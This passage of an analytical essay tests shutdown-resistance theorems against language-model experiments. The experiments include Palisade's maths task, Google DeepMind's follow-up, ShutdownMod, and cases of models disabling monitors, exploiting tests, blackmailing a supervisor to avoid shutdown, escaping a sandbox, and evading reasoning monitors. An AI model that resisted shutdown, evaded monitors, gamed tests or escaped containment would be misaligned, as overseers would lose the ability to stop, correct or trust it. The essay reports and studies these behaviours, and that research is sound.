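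A second test used three language models on coding tasks that they could complete only by exploiting the tests. According to the prompt, a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected that they intended to do this. When the prompt set passing the tests as the goal and mentioned a way to disable the monitor, the models disabled it in 73% of cases. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they did so in 1%. They still exploited the tests about 92% of the time, as expected, because the method leaves the original goal's faults for people to correct. The models were following a written description of the goal, so the result doesn't show that training can instil that goal.

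## Do trained models behave like the agents in the theorems?

The theorems describe agents that already have fixed preferences, know how people can shut them down, and look at least one step ahead. In Hudson's test with language models, changing only the goal in the prompt changed how the models behaved toward their monitor. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of how far language-model agents share the traits the theorems assume.

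### The maths task

The best-known test comes from *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish for Palisade Research, a US group that studies risks from AI. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a notice warned the model that running the command again would start a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

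The test resembles the situation in Thornley's First Theorem because the notice comes before the shutdown and the model can still affect whether it happens.

Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown more in some models than in others. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the models should comply even if this interrupted their task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

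Thorstad points out that this is a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that the problem was largely limited to one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from it. But 67% is still a high failure rate for a shutdown button, given the instruction to stop even if the work was unfinished.

### Fuller instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda built a similar test to find out why models resist. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), they report how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 runs of each version:

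| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention shutdown in advance | 7% |
| They tell the model to allow a shutdown if a notice appears | 84% |
| They rank shutdown above every other instruction and explain how to comply | 100% |
| They add that people will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| The original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

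These figures use a stricter measure than Palisade's. A model that looked around its files before complying counted as a failure, so the 7% doesn't mean Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. o3 and o4-mini were also given the third and fourth versions of the instructions, and neither tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

Gemini's written reasoning gives some idea of why it failed to comply despite the advance instruction. It wrote that it had to finish its task or save its progress, and in 89% of these failures it also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game may assume that the warning is another puzzle.

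Palisade's clearer instructions did not eliminate resistance, and they worked less well than the Google DeepMind team's instructions in that team's own test. A one-week project from December 2025, published by the training organisation BlueDot, compared the two in Palisade's test. With Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With the Google DeepMind instructions, it never resisted in another 100 runs.

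By the usual 95% standard, no failures in 1,000 runs could still mean a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and no failures in 100 runs could mean a rate of up to about 3%. Neither follow-up included Grok 4, the model on which clearer instructions had worked least well.

### Stop requests during software work

ShutdownMod covers newer models and more ordinary work. Biyani and colleagues (October 2026) took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted a shutdown request, and observed what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask a controller to check the request's digital signature. The planned 63,000 trials combined seven models, 150 recordings, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording.

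The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions). The table shows the percentage of responses in which each model postponed, refused or tried to keep working. The last column comes from an earlier version of the test that had no trusted operator or signature check.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check |
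|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

The first three columns make the models look slightly more compliant than they were, because they leave out replies that contained neither a stop nor any work. On Terminal-Bench, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a non-compliance rate of 8.5% but registered a stop in only 71.5% of trials.

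The large differences in the last column suggest that much of the apparent resistance came from doubt about who was asking. They can't be attributed entirely to the signature check, because the later version also spelled out how to stop and reminded the agent that it could verify the request. In the version without a check, Biyani and colleagues also planted fake requests in data that the agents read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fakes and Grok 4.6 for 15, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. A model that obeys any message resembling a shutdown request is easy for outsiders to switch off. This problem doesn't arise in the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, because its agent observes whether the programmers have pressed the button.

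On SWE-chat, 60.8% of failures came after the agent had confirmed that the shutdown request was genuine. In one SWE-bench trial, Kimi K3 verified the request and then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its finished repair. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures that had a usable label, the agent accepted the request in words but chose the option to postpone, apparently by mistake rather than to resist shutdown.

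A separate model classified the agents' stated reasons. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6% of failures), followed by the view that the task came first (22.0%). On SWE-bench, agents gave no reason in just over half of the failures, and in 14.4% they said the work was nearly finished. An agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

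Resistance did not always increase as the work neared completion. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, as fewer responses put the task first, questioned the request or cited nearly finished work.

Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. With the shutdown exchange included, the estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use averaged 0.81, so by this measure the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural as ordinary work. The study didn't measure whether the agents themselves recognised the test, but if they noticed the same signs, many could have told that the benchmark trials were tests.

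### Preferences, planning and knowledge of the switch

By Thornley's standard of reliable choice, a model that complies in 84% of runs has no preference between complying and not complying. But POST requires a lack of preference that persists when one option improves. The 84% is weak evidence of that, because random variation in the model's output could produce the same figure. The untrained language models that Cullen and colleagues tested were similarly inconsistent, paying to influence their shutdown about half the time.

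Behaviour also varied greatly with the prompt. We can still apply the First Theorem if we treat each prompt as creating an agent with its own preferences. The theorem then covers what that agent does within one conversation, but new instructions create a different agent. Results are therefore hard to carry over from one setting to another, and the theorem can't predict which preferences a new prompt will produce.

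Preferences may also differ between generations of models. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that older Claude models express a strong aversion to their own retirement and newer ones much less. The essay is unfinished advocacy against the way companies retire models, and what a model writes about its retirement may not predict what it does when it can prevent a shutdown.

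The planning assumption is easier to meet. Backward Induction only requires an agent to look one step ahead, and Gemini did this when it reasoned that the shutdown would keep it from submitting its answers. The Third Theorem requires an agent to trade a loss now against a gain later. The maths task hardly tests this, because interfering with the shutdown took only a few extra commands.

A case from July 2026 involved much more planning. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability got around their isolation from one another, organised a message board, reached the internet and set about evading the program that scored them. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Perez takes this as evidence that agents now act against the mechanisms meant to hold or halt them, even outside controlled tests. The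 case is good evidence that agents can plan around a restriction, but weaker evidence about shutdown, because they were evading a sandbox and a scorer, and Hugging Face did manage to stop the intrusion.

The experimenters told the models what the theorems assume agents know about the off switch. Palisade's notice explained what would start the shutdown, and the ShutdownMod instructions listed the agent's options. Neither experiment shows whether a model working on a task would look for its shutdown mechanism without such a prompt.

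### Unclear instructions or the theorems' motive?

The Google DeepMind team concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance in this test better than a drive to survive does. The results support this, because compliance became complete once the ranking was clear or shutdown no longer conflicted with the task. Even the threat of replacement made no difference.

A commenter on the post objects that this is still the behaviour people have long worried about, because the model works out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task and acts on that unless an instruction outweighs it. Designers can write an instruction against each behaviour they foresee, but the commenter doubts that this will work in the long run, especially as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers replies that he sees evidence only of models protecting a task somebody has just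 given them, not of training leaving them with a general tendency to preserve themselves. He considers the first much easier to control.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The First Theorem requires only that the agent prefer what happens if nobody presses the button, not that it wish to survive. Prompting a model to finish its work, with too little instruction about shutdown, can create that preference. A better prompt removes the preference but doesn't change what an agent that has it would do. So the follow-up is evidence against a fixed survival drive in these models, but not against the theorem's reasoning.

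Unclear instructions alone do not explain a few of the results well. One is Grok 4's 67%. Another comes from TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, which reports that Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. If a model were only trying to finish the maths problems, it should resist a permanent shutdown no more than a temporary one, since either would end the task. But the warning may also have made the scene look more like a test or a puzzle, so this result is suggestive at most. On the present evidence, competing instructions probably explain most of the resistance in the maths task, though some models may also have a weaker preference for staying on.

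In ShutdownMod, where agents could check who was asking them to stop, the best models of 2026 usually did. That fits Thorstad's view that a request can change what an agent prefers.

### Agents that could hide what they did

As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant in their test. Anthropic's Claude 4 tried something similar in a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes. The model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The experiment shows that a model can try to prevent a shutdown before anyone presses the button, but it doesn't measure how often a model would do so in real work.

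An agent that could alter its shutdown mechanism without leaving a trace would be harder to study than one that makes threats, because the tests record only what the experimenters can see. In the maths task, a model showed its resistance by answering more problems. In ShutdownMod, the agent could not reach the controller, and no proposed task command ran. The experiment counted a trial as a stop when the model gave the right response, but it did not check that a running process had ended.

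Suppose one agent always obeys, and another obeys unless it believes its chance of being caught is below 1%. If the second agent believes the chance is higher than that in every trial, both agents obey every time, and we couldn't distinguish them by running more trials of the same kind.

Reading a model's reasoning could help, but it is becoming less dependable. OpenAI reported in a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, that the model could evade monitors of its written reasoning under adversarial conditions. Most of this evidence came from tests that told Astra to evade the monitors, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But according to the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra covertly underperformed on a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it". An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6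 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

The shutdown tests also gave the agents their goals in the prompt or the recorded conversation. Biyani and colleagues warn that an agent pursuing a misaligned goal it learned in training might resist shutdown more. A better prompt may not remove such a goal, and the agent would have a reason to hide it during a test.
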